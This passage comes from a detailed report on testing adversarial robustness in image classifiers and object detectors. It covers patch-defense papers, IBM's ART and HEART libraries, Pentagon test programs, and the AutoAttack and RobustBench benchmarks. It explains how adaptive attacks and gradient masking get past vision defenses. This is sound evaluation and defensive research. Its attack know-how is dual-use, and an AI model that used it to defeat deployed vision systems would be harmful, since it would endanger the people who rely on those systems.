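Here $\overline{z}$ and $\underline{z}$ are the highest and lowest values of the layer's inputs, and |*W*| is the absolute values of the weights. The first term is the output at the middle of the input range, and the second is the furthest the output can move from there. If the correct category's lowest possible final score is higher than every other category's highest, no pattern at that location can change the answer. The check has to succeed at every location where a patch could go.

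The toy classifier from earlier sections, which answers "cat" when −*a* + 2*b* + *c* − 382 is above zero, fails this check. Suppose the image is (100, 150, 200) and a patch covers *b*. The middle of *b*'s range is 127.5, which gives a score of −27, and the score can move 255 either way. The classifier gets no certificate because the resulting range, −282 to 228, includes scores below zero. No other picture of a cat could get one either, because the classifier relies so heavily on *b* that when *b* is zero the score can't exceed −127. Chiang and colleagues train their networks on the bounds themselves, which pushes a network to rely on more of the image.

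On CIFAR-10, with a patch of 5×5 pixels (about 2.4% of the image), their best network had a certified accuracy of 30.3% and classified 47.8% of clean images correctly. An ordinary small network classified 66.5% of images correctly when they were clean and 0.4% under attack. Local Gradient Smoothing, tested the same way, fell from 22.1% to 0.5% once the attack took the defense into account. The certified figure is low, but no later attack with a patch of that size can reduce it.

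The method takes a lot of computation because it must separately check each of the 784 places a 5×5 patch can sit on a CIFAR-10 image. Chiang and colleagues thought it was unlikely to scale to ImageNet in that form. It also protects only classifiers, so a team defending an object detector in 2020 could not have used it.

### Segment and Complete

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) describes a defense that finds the patch and blacks it out before the image reaches the object detector. The researchers were at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland, and their GARD grant number contains the number of DARPA's 2019 call, which confirms one name on the second-hand list of GARD teams.

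The defense works in two steps. First, a small network, the segmenter, marks each pixel that it thinks belongs to a patch. Liu and colleagues trained it on 55,000 images with patches already in them, and then on fresh patches designed to fool the segmenter itself. Second, an algorithm completes the shape. An attacker might get the segmenter to miss part of a patch, so the algorithm looks for every square that roughly matches the marked pixels and blacks out all of them. If the true patch is a square of side *s*, then the whole patch disappears as long as

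$$\frac{\text{number of wrongly marked or missed pixels}}{s^2}\le\gamma$$

where γ is the error the algorithm tolerates. The defender doesn't know how wrong the segmenter will be. The algorithm therefore starts with γ = 0.1 and raises it step by step until some square fits.

Liu and colleagues tested the defense against two attacks on each of 1,000 COCO images. One attack targeted only the detector, and the other targeted both the detector and the defense. The second attack used a form of BPDA to get gradients through the defense's yes-or-no decisions. The table gives mAP on a scale of 100 for 100×100-pixel patches.

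| Defense | No attack | Attack on the detector only | Attack on the detector and the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Adversarial training | 40.2 | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 |

Segment and Complete recovered 29.6 of the 34.6 points lost to the attack, a DFOM of 0.86 by DARPA's formula. Its DFOM on xView's satellite images was 0.77. Both scores are above the Phase 2 goal of 0.7 but below the Phase 3 goal of 0.95.

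The JPEG row helps to explain one of Armory's baselines. Using a model that Armory supplied, Liu and colleagues found that JPEG compression raised the score under attack on xView from 5.3 to 15.9 when the attacker ignored the defense, but only to 8.3 when the attacker took it into account. Armory had reported a rise from 7.6 to 9.2 for the same patch size. The settings differ, but Armory's small gain looks much closer to the second result. So Two Six's patch attacks on xView probably took the defense into account, unlike its transfer test on aerial photographs.

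The other preprocessing defenses in the table lost about half their score when the attack accounted for them, while Segment and Complete lost one point. This could mean that the defense was very good or that the attack on it was poor. Liu and colleagues tested two more elaborate versions of the attack, and both did worse than the simple one. But all three versions had the same objective and differed in how they approximated the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues had found the year before that many failed attacks used the wrong objective.

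The published algorithm suggests a better goal for an attacker, which is to make the segmenter mark only part of the patch. Suppose it marks only a 25×25 corner of a 100×100 patch. A small square fits the marked pixels perfectly, so the search stops at the first value of γ and the algorithm blacks out little more than that corner, leaving over 90% of the patch. The guarantee would still hold but wouldn't help, because it doesn't cover a segmenter this inaccurate. An attacker may not be able to steer the segmenter that precisely, and training on hostile patches makes it harder. Before the shape completion step added the last few points, the score under the combined attack was 40.5 with that training and 18.7 without it.

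### PatchZero

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), also funded by GARD, proposed nearly the same idea at about the same time. Its network marks the patch and fills it with the average color of the dataset. The method does not assume that the patch is square, so it has no shape completion step and only widens the marked area by a few pixels to catch the edges. Xu and colleagues trained the network first on patches made without taking it into account, then on BPDA attacks against the whole system. Starting with the second stage would have failed, because an untrained network gives the attacker random gradients, and the resulting patches are useless for training.

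On PASCAL VOC, another standard set of labeled photographs, masked PGD cut an undefended detector's average precision from 49.2 to 6.5. PatchZero raised it to 41.5 when the attack ignored the defense and to 35.1 when the attack accounted for it. A perfect patch-finder would have reached 43.0. The gap between the two attacks was wider on ImageNet classification, where PatchZero's accuracy was 75.6% when the attack ignored the defense and 55.5% when it accounted for it.

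These drops are more reassuring than Segment and Complete's one-point drop because they show that the adaptive attack had an effect. PatchZero's DFOM on PASCAL VOC was 0.67 under the adaptive attack, just short of the Phase 2 goal. Its DIBD against JPEG compression would be 1.2, below the Phase 1 goal of 1.3. The DIBD is unfair to PatchZero, however, because Xu and colleagues tested JPEG compression only against an attack that was not designed to counter it.

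Xu and colleagues also tested a version of PatchZero trained only on square patches on DAPRICOT, where the green screens are diamonds, octagons and rectangles. Masked PGD cut the undefended detector's mAP from 27.3 to zero, but with PatchZero the score was 20.7. This is good evidence that the defense works on new shapes. It is weaker evidence of robustness, because they describe the attack only as masked PGD with 100 steps, and it may not have been adapted to the defense.

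Xu and colleagues doubted the adaptive test that Liu's team had run on Segment and Complete, which passed the gradient through each yes-or-no step unchanged. Xu's team replaced the step with a smooth S-shaped curve, which is steep only near the point where a pixel's label flips, and believed that this made the attack stronger. They couldn't check, because Liu's code was not yet public and the two groups had used different datasets and attack settings. GARD funded both groups as well as Armory, which was built to let people run defenses against the same attacks. The program's evaluators may well have compared the two, but the published papers include no comparison.

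### The 2025 retest

Three years later, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) independently tested Segment and Complete and 10 other defenses on pedestrian detection in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They used 13 published attacks on 11 detectors to make 94 patches, most of them designed to hide the person wearing or holding them, and pasted these into 94,000 images.

The patches target undefended detectors, so for the defenses these images are transfer attacks, as with APRICOT's photographs. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran adaptive attacks separately. The next table gives the average precision for finding people in the fixed images, averaged over the detectors, beside the team's results under adaptive attack for the nine defenses without proofs.

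| Defense | Score on fixed images | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | |
| NutNet | 76.5 | Weaker than DIFFender |
| PAD | 76.1 | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | Affected |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 71.6 | Bypassed fairly easily |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | Affected |
| Segment and Complete | 60.9 | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | 58.9 | Held relatively well |
| Zmask | 56.7 | Held relatively well |
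| DIFFender | 56.2 | Held relatively well |

The paper's main text describes and charts the adaptive results but gives no scores, so it is hard to say how badly Segment and Complete failed. The two columns differ considerably. Local Gradient Smoothing, which Chiang and colleagues had broken on classifiers in 2020, comes fourth on the fixed images. The three defenses at the bottom are among the few that held up against adaptive attacks, so anyone who chose a defense from the first column alone would probably have chosen badly.

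Segment and Complete also had trouble with ordinary attacks. Liu and colleagues had reported that it handled attack methods not used in its training, but the two they tried were closely related to PGD. Zheng and colleagues found that it missed patches that looked different from its training patches. Against one, AdvCloak, the detector scored only 4.2 with the defense running. Retraining the segmenter on the new images raised that to 71.3, even though they did not include AdvCloak. Much of the problem was therefore the narrow set of training patches, which a defender can fix, but the improvement from retraining does not show that the defense would survive another adaptive attack.

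Some patches look like a dog or a cartoon instead of a block of noise. The Segment and Complete defense rarely detected these patches, but they were also weak attacks. Against one type, the undefended detectors still scored 73.5, and adding the defense did not change the score.

PAD held up best among the defenses that look for patches, but Zheng and colleagues' explanation is worrying. PAD relies on the Segment Anything Model, a large general-purpose program for outlining objects, and they think its complexity makes the gradients hard for an attacker to use. They credit DIFFender's resistance to the randomness of its image generator. These are two of the three kinds of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had described in 2018, and attackers had beaten both. A failed attack on PAD or DIFFender may show only that nobody has yet built an attack that works. The explanation for Jedi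 and Zmask is more convincing. Jedi looks for regions of dense, unpredictable detail, and Zmask looks for regions that cause abnormally strong activity inside the detector. An attacker can avoid both signs, but a patch without them does less damage.

PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for a moving vehicle. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches at several distances, angles and light levels. Many other defenses beat PAD on those photos because it tended to mistake people for patches and erase them.

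Two defenses in the study come with proofs, which are its only results that don't depend on how good the attacker was. Against one patch per image, these defenses brought YOLOv3, a common detector, to a score of about 69, compared with 87 for NutNet and 32 with no defense. Both assume limits on the number and size of patches, and one gets much slower as the number grows.

The retest reflects poorly on how GARD-funded researchers tested their own work. Liu and colleagues followed the academic testing standards of the time about as well as most researchers did. They attacked the whole system, tried several versions of the attack and reported the strongest, yet a different group still got past the defense. The retest covers only one of the three GARD-funded defenses described here, because Zheng's team did not test PatchZero and Chiang's defense is for classifiers. GARD's own evaluators have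 not published their findings, so it is unclear whether they had already broken Segment and Complete.

APRICOT's photographs could not have revealed the problem, because Segment and Complete, which Zheng and colleagues easily bypassed, and PAD, which withstood their attacks, score within about a tenth of a percentage point of each other on them. Liu and colleagues trained a version of Segment and Complete on most of the photographs and tested it on the 138 in the development set, where it cut the rate of successful targeted attacks from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from 11 photographs to 3. *PAD* (2024) gives a success rate of 2.27% for PAD, which had seen no patches in training. That figure matches 23 of the full 1,011 photographs, so the two percentages probably come from different sets of photographs.

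## The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and military testers

For its attacks, Armory relied heavily on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a free software library that IBM released in April 2018, ten months before DARPA announced GARD. Draper, GARD's manager, saw ART as a tool for people who build AI systems and Armory as its counterpart for people who test them. ART has outlasted the original Armory, and Pentagon testers now have their own version of ART.

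### One interface for every model

An attack mainly needs a model's answers and gradients. PyTorch, TensorFlow and other machine-learning libraries supply these in different ways, so without a common interface someone would have to rewrite every attack for each library. ART provides that interface through a wrapper, a layer of code around the model that offers the same functions whichever library the model comes from. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes wrappers for models from nine libraries, and one for any Python function that returns answers. The user supplies the model, the size of its inputs and the range of allowed pixel values, and can add a list of defenses for the wrapper to apply in order.

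Black-box attacks need only the wrapper's answers. White-box attacks also use two gradient functions, one for the loss and one for the score of each category. The second can return gradients either for the probabilities or for the raw scores behind them, and that choice can decide whether an attack works. The toy classifier from earlier sections shows why. When its defender multiplied the scores by 100, the gradient of the loss vanished, although the classifier's answers stayed the same. For the original image, (100, 150, 200), a wrapper around that version would return these values:

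| What the attack requests | What it gets |
|---|---|
| Probability of "cat" | 1 |
| Gradient of the loss | (0, 0, 0) |
| Raw score for "cat" | 180 |
| Gradient of the raw score | (−10, 20, 10) |

PGD uses the gradient of the loss, which is zero here, so it never moves from its starting point. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the gradient of the raw scores, and the last row is enough to lead it to an image such as (104, 143, 197), which the classifier labels "dog." ART includes both attacks, so a tester who runs both will notice that something is wrong with the first result.

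Version 1.0.0, from November 2019, had 18 evasion attacks and a second kind of wrapper, Expectation over Transformation, which averages over a defense's randomness. It also had nine defenses, including JPEG compression, thermometer encoding and PixelDefend. Athalye and colleagues had beaten all three in February 2018. Including a defense did not mean recommending it, but a developer who tested one of these three only with ordinary PGD could badly overrate it.

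### An evaluation of five pictures

HEART (the Hardened Extension of ART) is IBM's version of the library for Pentagon testers. One of its tutorials, HEART's *How to Simulate AutoAttack*, goes through a whole evaluation that takes less than two minutes to run:

1. The tester loads a small network that sorts overhead pictures into six categories, such as oil tankers and construction sites.
2. The tester wraps the network, stating the input size, the number of categories and the range of pixel values.
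3. The tester sets up ten versions of PGD. All have a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they differ in the size or number of their steps.
4. HEART runs all ten on five pictures and can keep, for each picture, the successful attack that changed it least.
5. HEART reports the accuracy on clean pictures (100%), the accuracy under attack (0%) and the average size of the changes.

The network has no defense, so the zero result is no surprise. The attack could also change each pixel by up to about 25 out of 255, three times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The best attack on one picture needed far less. It took ten steps of 0.001 each, so no pixel can have changed by more than 0.01, which is under 3 out of 255.

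The tutorial's title is misleading. AutoAttack is an academic suite of four attacks, but the tutorial runs ten settings of one attack, PGD, and includes the standard suite only if the tester turns it on. HEART's developers tell readers to try other settings and attacks, but a beginner could replace the network with a defended one, run the ten PGD versions and report that the defense had survived AutoAttack. None of the ten takes more than ten steps, a weakness that Tramèr and colleagues also found in the original tests of one of the thirteen defenses they broke.

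### What GARD added to ART

*The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, IBM's 2018 launch announcement, described measuring a model's robustness, hardening it and detecting attacks as they happen. Later that year the project had almost 300 stars (user bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*. Version 1.0.0 came out a month before GARD's planned start, so the wrappers and the basic set of attacks did not come out of GARD.

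Credit for the library's later development is harder to assign. In 2021 DARPA wrote that GARD was working to mature the library, adding datasets and evaluation methodology. Draper said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that GARD had "made it better." ART's developers acknowledge partial support from DARPA contract HR001120C0013 in PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.18*.

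None of these sources lists the features DARPA's money paid for. It probably helped with version 1.4, released in 2020, which extended ART from classification to object detection and speech recognition. Armory began testing defenses on both tasks late that year, so GARD's teams needed those features. The same release added attacks that steal a model or reveal whether a particular person's record was in its training data, which have little to do with GARD's purpose. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* presents them as a concern for companies under privacy rules and doesn't mention DARPA. By then more than 40 people had contributed to ART, and IBM had donated it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, so GARD seems to have paid to extend a project that was already doing well.

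### What a pass is worth

*RMF* (2024), a proposal for measuring the risks of machine-learning models, bases its measurements on ART's attacks because anyone can repeat a test that uses a shared library. To measure the risk of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that an attacker plants through poisoned training data, the tester specifies how many items to poison, which labels to attack and which wrong answer the attacker wants. ART runs the attack and returns the model's scores with clean and with poisoned data. Another tester with the same settings should get about the same figures, but those figures apply only to that attack and don't measure the risk from a cleverer one.

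Repeating a test also requires the same version of the library. In 2025, ART's maintainers dropped support for two older machine-learning frameworks and removed every attack that worked only with them, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*. Anyone checking a result from one of those attacks has to use an earlier release.

Libraries also help testers expose careless claims. The toy classifier that rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 5 has a gradient of zero for both the loss and the raw score, so PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack both fail. ART also has attacks that use only a model's final answers. They start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move it toward the original while the model still gets it wrong. Suppose the starting image is (116, 134, 184), which rounds to (115, 135, 185), scores −42 and gets the label "dog." Halfway to the original is (108, 142,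 192), which scores −22 after rounding. It is still labeled "dog" and is now within the budget of 8. The success of an attack without gradients where gradient-based attacks failed is a sign of gradient masking. The tester could use the same wrapper for every attack.

A defense that withstands every attack in the library may still be weak. General attacks are designed to change a model's answer, but some defenses have a second part that an attacker must also get past. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, needed a new objective to beat the defense with a detector for each category, and a library can't include such an objective until someone has thought of it. The library is also public, so developers can adjust a defense until it passes, perhaps without meaning to.

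Defenders of attack libraries reasonably reply that most organizations run no test at all. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), 25 of the 28 organizations interviewed said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Similarly, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) listed three key problems in its *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), the first being that its AI testers lacked maturity and knowledge of the field. Few people can build an adaptive attack, so requiring one for every model would in practice leave most models untested.

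The reply is strongest for models that nobody has tried to defend. Ordinary PGD breaks them, as it did with the five pictures, and gives a tester an accurate, useful result in two minutes. The reply is much weaker for defended models, because ordinary attacks can make them look more robust than they are. CDAO wants to help testers without machine-learning expertise reach "an ~80-90% solution." That is a sensible target for most testing, but an attacker will look for weaknesses the tests missed.

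### Pentagon tools after GARD

CDAO asked industry for test software in November 2022 (Bennet, 2022, *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*). The program, called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), started with software that classifies images or finds objects in them. It tests models on their own, before anyone installs them in a larger system. Kitware, one of its contractors, explains in *CDAO JATIC* that the program was needed because Pentagon programs were each developing their own test tools, with little assurance that the tools would work together.

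CDAO's 2024 slides list eleven JATIC tools, and the first two are ART and Armory. Most of the others deal with different problems, such as mislabeled data. HEART, the version of ART adapted for this set, contains a selection of ART's methods, uses the interface that JATIC's tools share, and has a graphical front end for people who write little code. IBM made it with JATIC for uses such as drones and surveillance, according to a presenter's page for the 2025 *DATAWorks* conference. One of its attacks, GRAPHITE, works out the size and shape of a patch that an attacker could apply as stickers, allows for changes in viewpoint and lighting, and can work using only the model's final answers.

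Two Six archived GARD's version of Armory in 2024 and replaced it with armory-library, which it built with money from DARPA and JATIC. The new version covers less. Its developers say it specializes in evasion attacks and plan to add poisoning in later releases, whereas GARD's Armory had tested poisoning from the first round. The new version has also attracted few outsiders. Armory's entry on the software index Ecosyste.ms shows 18 stars, 61 downloads in a month and three people changing the code over a year. Five people had opened all 117 bug reports and requests, and the most active of them was one of the library's own authors. The software also required exactly ART 1.15.1, so its users went without the attacks that ART gained later, such as the two in NewReleases' *ART 1.19.0*.

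In the Open Source Initiative podcast, Draper said he hoped a community would form around ART, with many people working on a defense whenever a new attack appeared. The defense would then spread quickly because everyone used the same interface. He didn't expect any defense to stay perfect. ART already had a community when DARPA arrived, and it has a large following. By June 2026 it had about 1.9 million downloads, 27,716 of them in the previous 30 days, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. That count includes automated downloads, but it is hundreds of times armory-library's.

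ART's upkeep has slowed, too. Its maintainers had put out 67 releases, about one every five weeks on average, but by June 2026 they had released nothing for eleven months. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists three security flaws in releases up to 1.20.1, then the latest, each rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. They affect an optional component for running tests on a cluster of computers. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes one that lets an attacker hide commands in a model file, which run when the tester's software loads the file. This is a problem because testers use ART to check models from suppliers they may not trust.

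### Who has used the tools

There is good evidence that the Pentagon offers these tools but very little that its test offices use them. Payne (2025) posted CDAO's official demonstration of JATIC, filmed in April 2024. It shows a junior test engineer and an experienced developer working with VisDrone, a set of drone images, rather than a system in service. CDAO's slides name the tools and their makers but no program that had run them. The slides also list lessons from CDAO's support of real programs, such as keeping test data separate from training data, but none of the lessons concerns attackers. As of July 2026, CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page still offered JATIC as a resource, but none of the six questions it gives programs to ask themselves about testing concerns attackers. Some offices may well have used ART or HEART without publishing anything, since results on military systems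 would often be secret.

DARPA announced its SABER red-teaming program in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), where program manager Nathaniel Bastian said there was no well-developed way to check AI systems already on the battlefield for such weaknesses. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody had practically demonstrated the attacks from the research literature in operational settings, so the risks "remain largely unknown." These statements suggest that neither GARD's tools nor JATIC's had met the need by then. They are not quite a judgment of GARD, however, because it had deliberately excluded military systems.

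SABER's method is closer to an adaptive attack than to running existing attacks from a library. Over 24 months, its red team is to hold a series of exercises attacking ground and air vehicles that the military could deploy within one to three years, developing new techniques as it goes. DARPA told applicants that the team would get details of the vehicles when the program started and as the exercises took shape. That gives the attackers time to study a particular target, which people running stock attacks don't need to do.

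Another organization will need to take over the red team's methods when SABER ends. In its call for proposals, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, DARPA says they are for operational testing, in which the military tries out a system under realistic conditions. The Pentagon office that oversees this testing went from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Government Accountability Office found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The office is therefore unlikely to build adaptive attacks itself.

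In March 2026, more than three years after the first JATIC call, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies sought another common test system. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) describes a request for software that could assess any AI system against the government's criteria and attack it automatically, including with adversarial prompts. JATIC's first tools dealt with images, so the request may reflect the arrival of language models more than disappointment with JATIC.

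CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in the fall of 2026, after a presidential order required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence." Its head, Cameron Stanley, announced that existing programs would continue, which should include JATIC. But Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office has removed details of its priorities and structure from its website, where the leadership page now lists only Stanley and a deputy.

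## AutoAttack and RobustBench, the academic benchmark

ART supplies attacks, but the tester still has to choose among them and set each one up, and a bad choice can make a weak model look strong. In March 2020, three months after GARD's planned start, Croce and Hein of the University of Tübingen published AutoAttack, a test designed to remove those choices by running four attacks with fixed settings. In their paper, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, they blamed the field's faulty evaluations on the lack of a procedure that works on any new defense without adjustment. AutoAttack is now the usual test for defenses against small changes to images.

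### Four attacks with fixed settings

Ordinary PGD needs a step size, and the best one varies from model to model. AutoAttack uses Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size as it goes. With a budget of 8/255, it starts with steps of 16/255, large enough to cross the whole allowed range at once. It checks its progress after 22 of its 100 steps, and then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss so far has stopped rising, APGD halves the step size and returns to the image that produced that loss.

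Croce and Hein compared APGD with six ordinary versions of PGD on 43 models. With the usual loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were defenses that masked their gradients, where very large steps worked better because they amounted to a random search.

AutoAttack runs APGD twice, with a different loss each time, because the usual loss can hide the gradient. That happened to the toy classifier when its defender multiplied the scores by 100. Croce and Hein's remedy is a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

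$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here *z* stands for the raw scores, *y* is the correct category, and *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose a model scores an image of a cat 5 for "cat," 3 for "dog" and 1 for "ship." The DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. If the defender multiplies every score by 100, the DLR is −200/400, still −0.5, so the attacker gets the same gradient. AutoAttack uses a variant of the DLR that targets one wrong category at a time, and it tries nine wrong categories for each image.

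The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest change that produces an error. It approximates the boundary between the correct category and a wrong one as a flat surface, moves the image toward that surface, and repeats both steps as the approximation improves. The attack succeeds if the change it finds fits within the budget.

The fourth attack in AutoAttack uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes the method, a random search that changes square blocks of pixels at random positions. AutoAttack lets it query the model up to 5,000 times per image and see the output scores.

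Croce and Hein kept every setting the same for all models and datasets. The tester supplies only the model, the images and the budget.

### Counting the worst case

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model labels it correctly under all four attacks. Suppose that, without any attack, a model labels images 1 through 9 correctly and image 10 incorrectly.

| Attack | Images it fools | Accuracy under this attack alone |
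|---|---|---|
| APGD, usual loss | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| APGD, DLR loss | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 50% |
| FAB | 1, 4, 5 | 60% |
| Square Attack | 2, 6 | 70% |
| All four | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 30% |

Only images 7, 8 and 9 survive all four attacks, so the robust accuracy is 30%. Averaging the four results would have given 60%, and reporting the strongest single attack would have given 50%. To save time, AutoAttack runs the attacks in order and tries each one only on the images where the earlier attacks failed. FAB would add nothing in this example, because the two versions of APGD had already succeeded on images 1, 4 and 5.

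Some real models resist one attack almost completely but fail against another. The next table gives Croce and Hein's results for five CIFAR-10 models, each labeled with the names of the researchers who built it.

| Model | Claimed | APGD, usual loss | APGD, DLR loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
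| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Atzmon's model shows why the second loss matters. It classified 81.3% of clean images correctly, and APGD with the usual cross-entropy loss barely lowered that accuracy, while APGD with the DLR loss halved it. On Mądry's adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other, as one would expect of a model that doesn't mask its gradients.

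### What the test found in 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. For 48 of the 49 models without randomness, AutoAttack measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had claimed. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8 of those. For the one exception, AutoAttack measured an accuracy 0.03 points higher than claimed, and that model's makers had run PGD from 180 starting points. AutoAttack also measured a lower accuracy than claimed in all nine of its tests on randomized models, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

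Two models whose accuracy fell to zero under AutoAttack used defenses that Tramèr and colleagues had broken by hand a month earlier. One defense trained a group of networks to make different mistakes, and the other replaced the usual training loss. AutoAttack broke both without anyone having to study them. This is good evidence that much bad testing came from poor settings and too few kinds of attack, which a fixed procedure can correct.

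Croce and Hein did not present AutoAttack as the strongest possible attack. They wanted it to be the minimum test for any new defense.

### RobustBench's entry rules

Croce and colleagues released RobustBench in October 2020 to rank models by their AutoAttack scores. Anyone can submit a model that comes with a public paper and trained weights, and the organizers run the test. The main leaderboards use a budget of 8 out of 255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and 4 out of 255 for ImageNet.

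RobustBench excludes three kinds of model. The first kind has zero gradients, as with thermometer encoding, and is excluded because attackers would need a substitute gradient and no single substitute works for every defense. The second kind produces outputs that vary from run to run, which is a problem because averaging over the randomness isn't always enough and robust accuracy becomes hard to define. The third kind, which includes Defense-GAN, solves an optimization problem for each input, and tracing gradients through the whole process is difficult or takes a lot of computation.

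Croce and colleagues argued that defenses of these kinds often make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They preferred to leave some defenses out rather than publish a ranking that couldn't be trusted. They admitted that the rules could bias the leaderboard, and promised to relax them if someone found a reliable standard test.

RobustBench also flags models that get past its rules but may be scored too high. Square Attack should normally lower accuracy very little further, because it uses less information about the model than the attacks before it. If it lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, AutoAttack warns that its result may be unreliable, and the leaderboard marks the model. Anyone can submit results from a better attack, and RobustBench then shows the lowest accuracy measured beside the AutoAttack score.

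In 2021 only one model carried the mark, the one by Xiao and colleagues, which keeps only the largest values in each layer. Its measured accuracy depended heavily on the effort behind the attack:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original paper's attacks | 52.4% |
| AutoAttack | 18.5% |
| Square Attack with 30 restarts, by the RobustBench team | 7.4% |
| Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack | 0.16% |

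AutoAttack's estimate of 18.5% closed most of the gap between the claimed robust accuracy and the true one, and the warning was correct that the true accuracy was lower still. But anyone who ignored the warning and relied on the 18.5% figure would have been badly wrong.

### The records in 2026

Bunzel's figure of 75.28% for the best CIFAR-10 model came from AutoAttack. The model list that Croce and colleagues publish with RobustBench's software records the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached. In May 2026 it ranked the same model second, at 73.10%, behind Bartoldson and colleagues' network at 73.71%. The best ImageNet model, a large network trained with a method called MIMIR, reaches 59.68% under attack and 78.62% on clean images.

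The second-ranked model is Bartoldson's network with an addition from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). When a value inside the trained network is close to its average over the training images, MeanSparse replaces it with that average before it reaches the next layer. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the picture but give an attacker something to exploit.

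Amini and colleagues applied this to the top model on four leaderboards and reported a new AutoAttack record on each. On RobustBench's list, all four modified models score below the originals:

| Leaderboard | Original model | With MeanSparse, as reported | With MeanSparse, as listed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, budget 8 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
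| CIFAR-100, budget 8 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, budget 4 | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

The list doesn't show which attack produced each lower figure, but the likely cause is that MeanSparse blocks some gradients. When it replaces a value with a constant, the gradient through that value is zero, which is why Amini and colleagues could not train the network with MeanSparse already in place. Attacks that follow gradients therefore lose some of the gradient information they use. The network as a whole still has gradients, so RobustBench's first rule doesn't exclude it. BPDA, which ignores the replacement on the backward pass, would restore the missing information. Amini and colleagues also chose how wide a band of values to replace by trying several widths and keeping the one with the best measured robustness, which can easily favor the width that weakens the test most.

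If this explanation is right, MeanSparse lowered each model's robustness by about half a point while raising its AutoAttack score by about two points. It would then be a small case of gradient masking at the top of the leaderboard, from a team that used the standard test as intended.

The longer-term trend looks more reliable. In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, Mądry's original network kept 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best CIFAR-10 model kept 59.5%. The record is now about 14 points above that. The gains have come mostly from adversarial training with more data and larger networks. They have stopped for now, since none of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's count is from after 2024.

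### Defenses that change with each input

RobustBench excludes a popular family of defenses that do extra computation on every input, either to clean up the image or to adjust the network before it makes a prediction. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine of them in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. The table shows the eight tested on CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8.

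| What the defense does | Claimed | Retested | Underlying model alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the image's features through a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Shifts the image to raise the loss for every category | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Shifts the image toward the model's own first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
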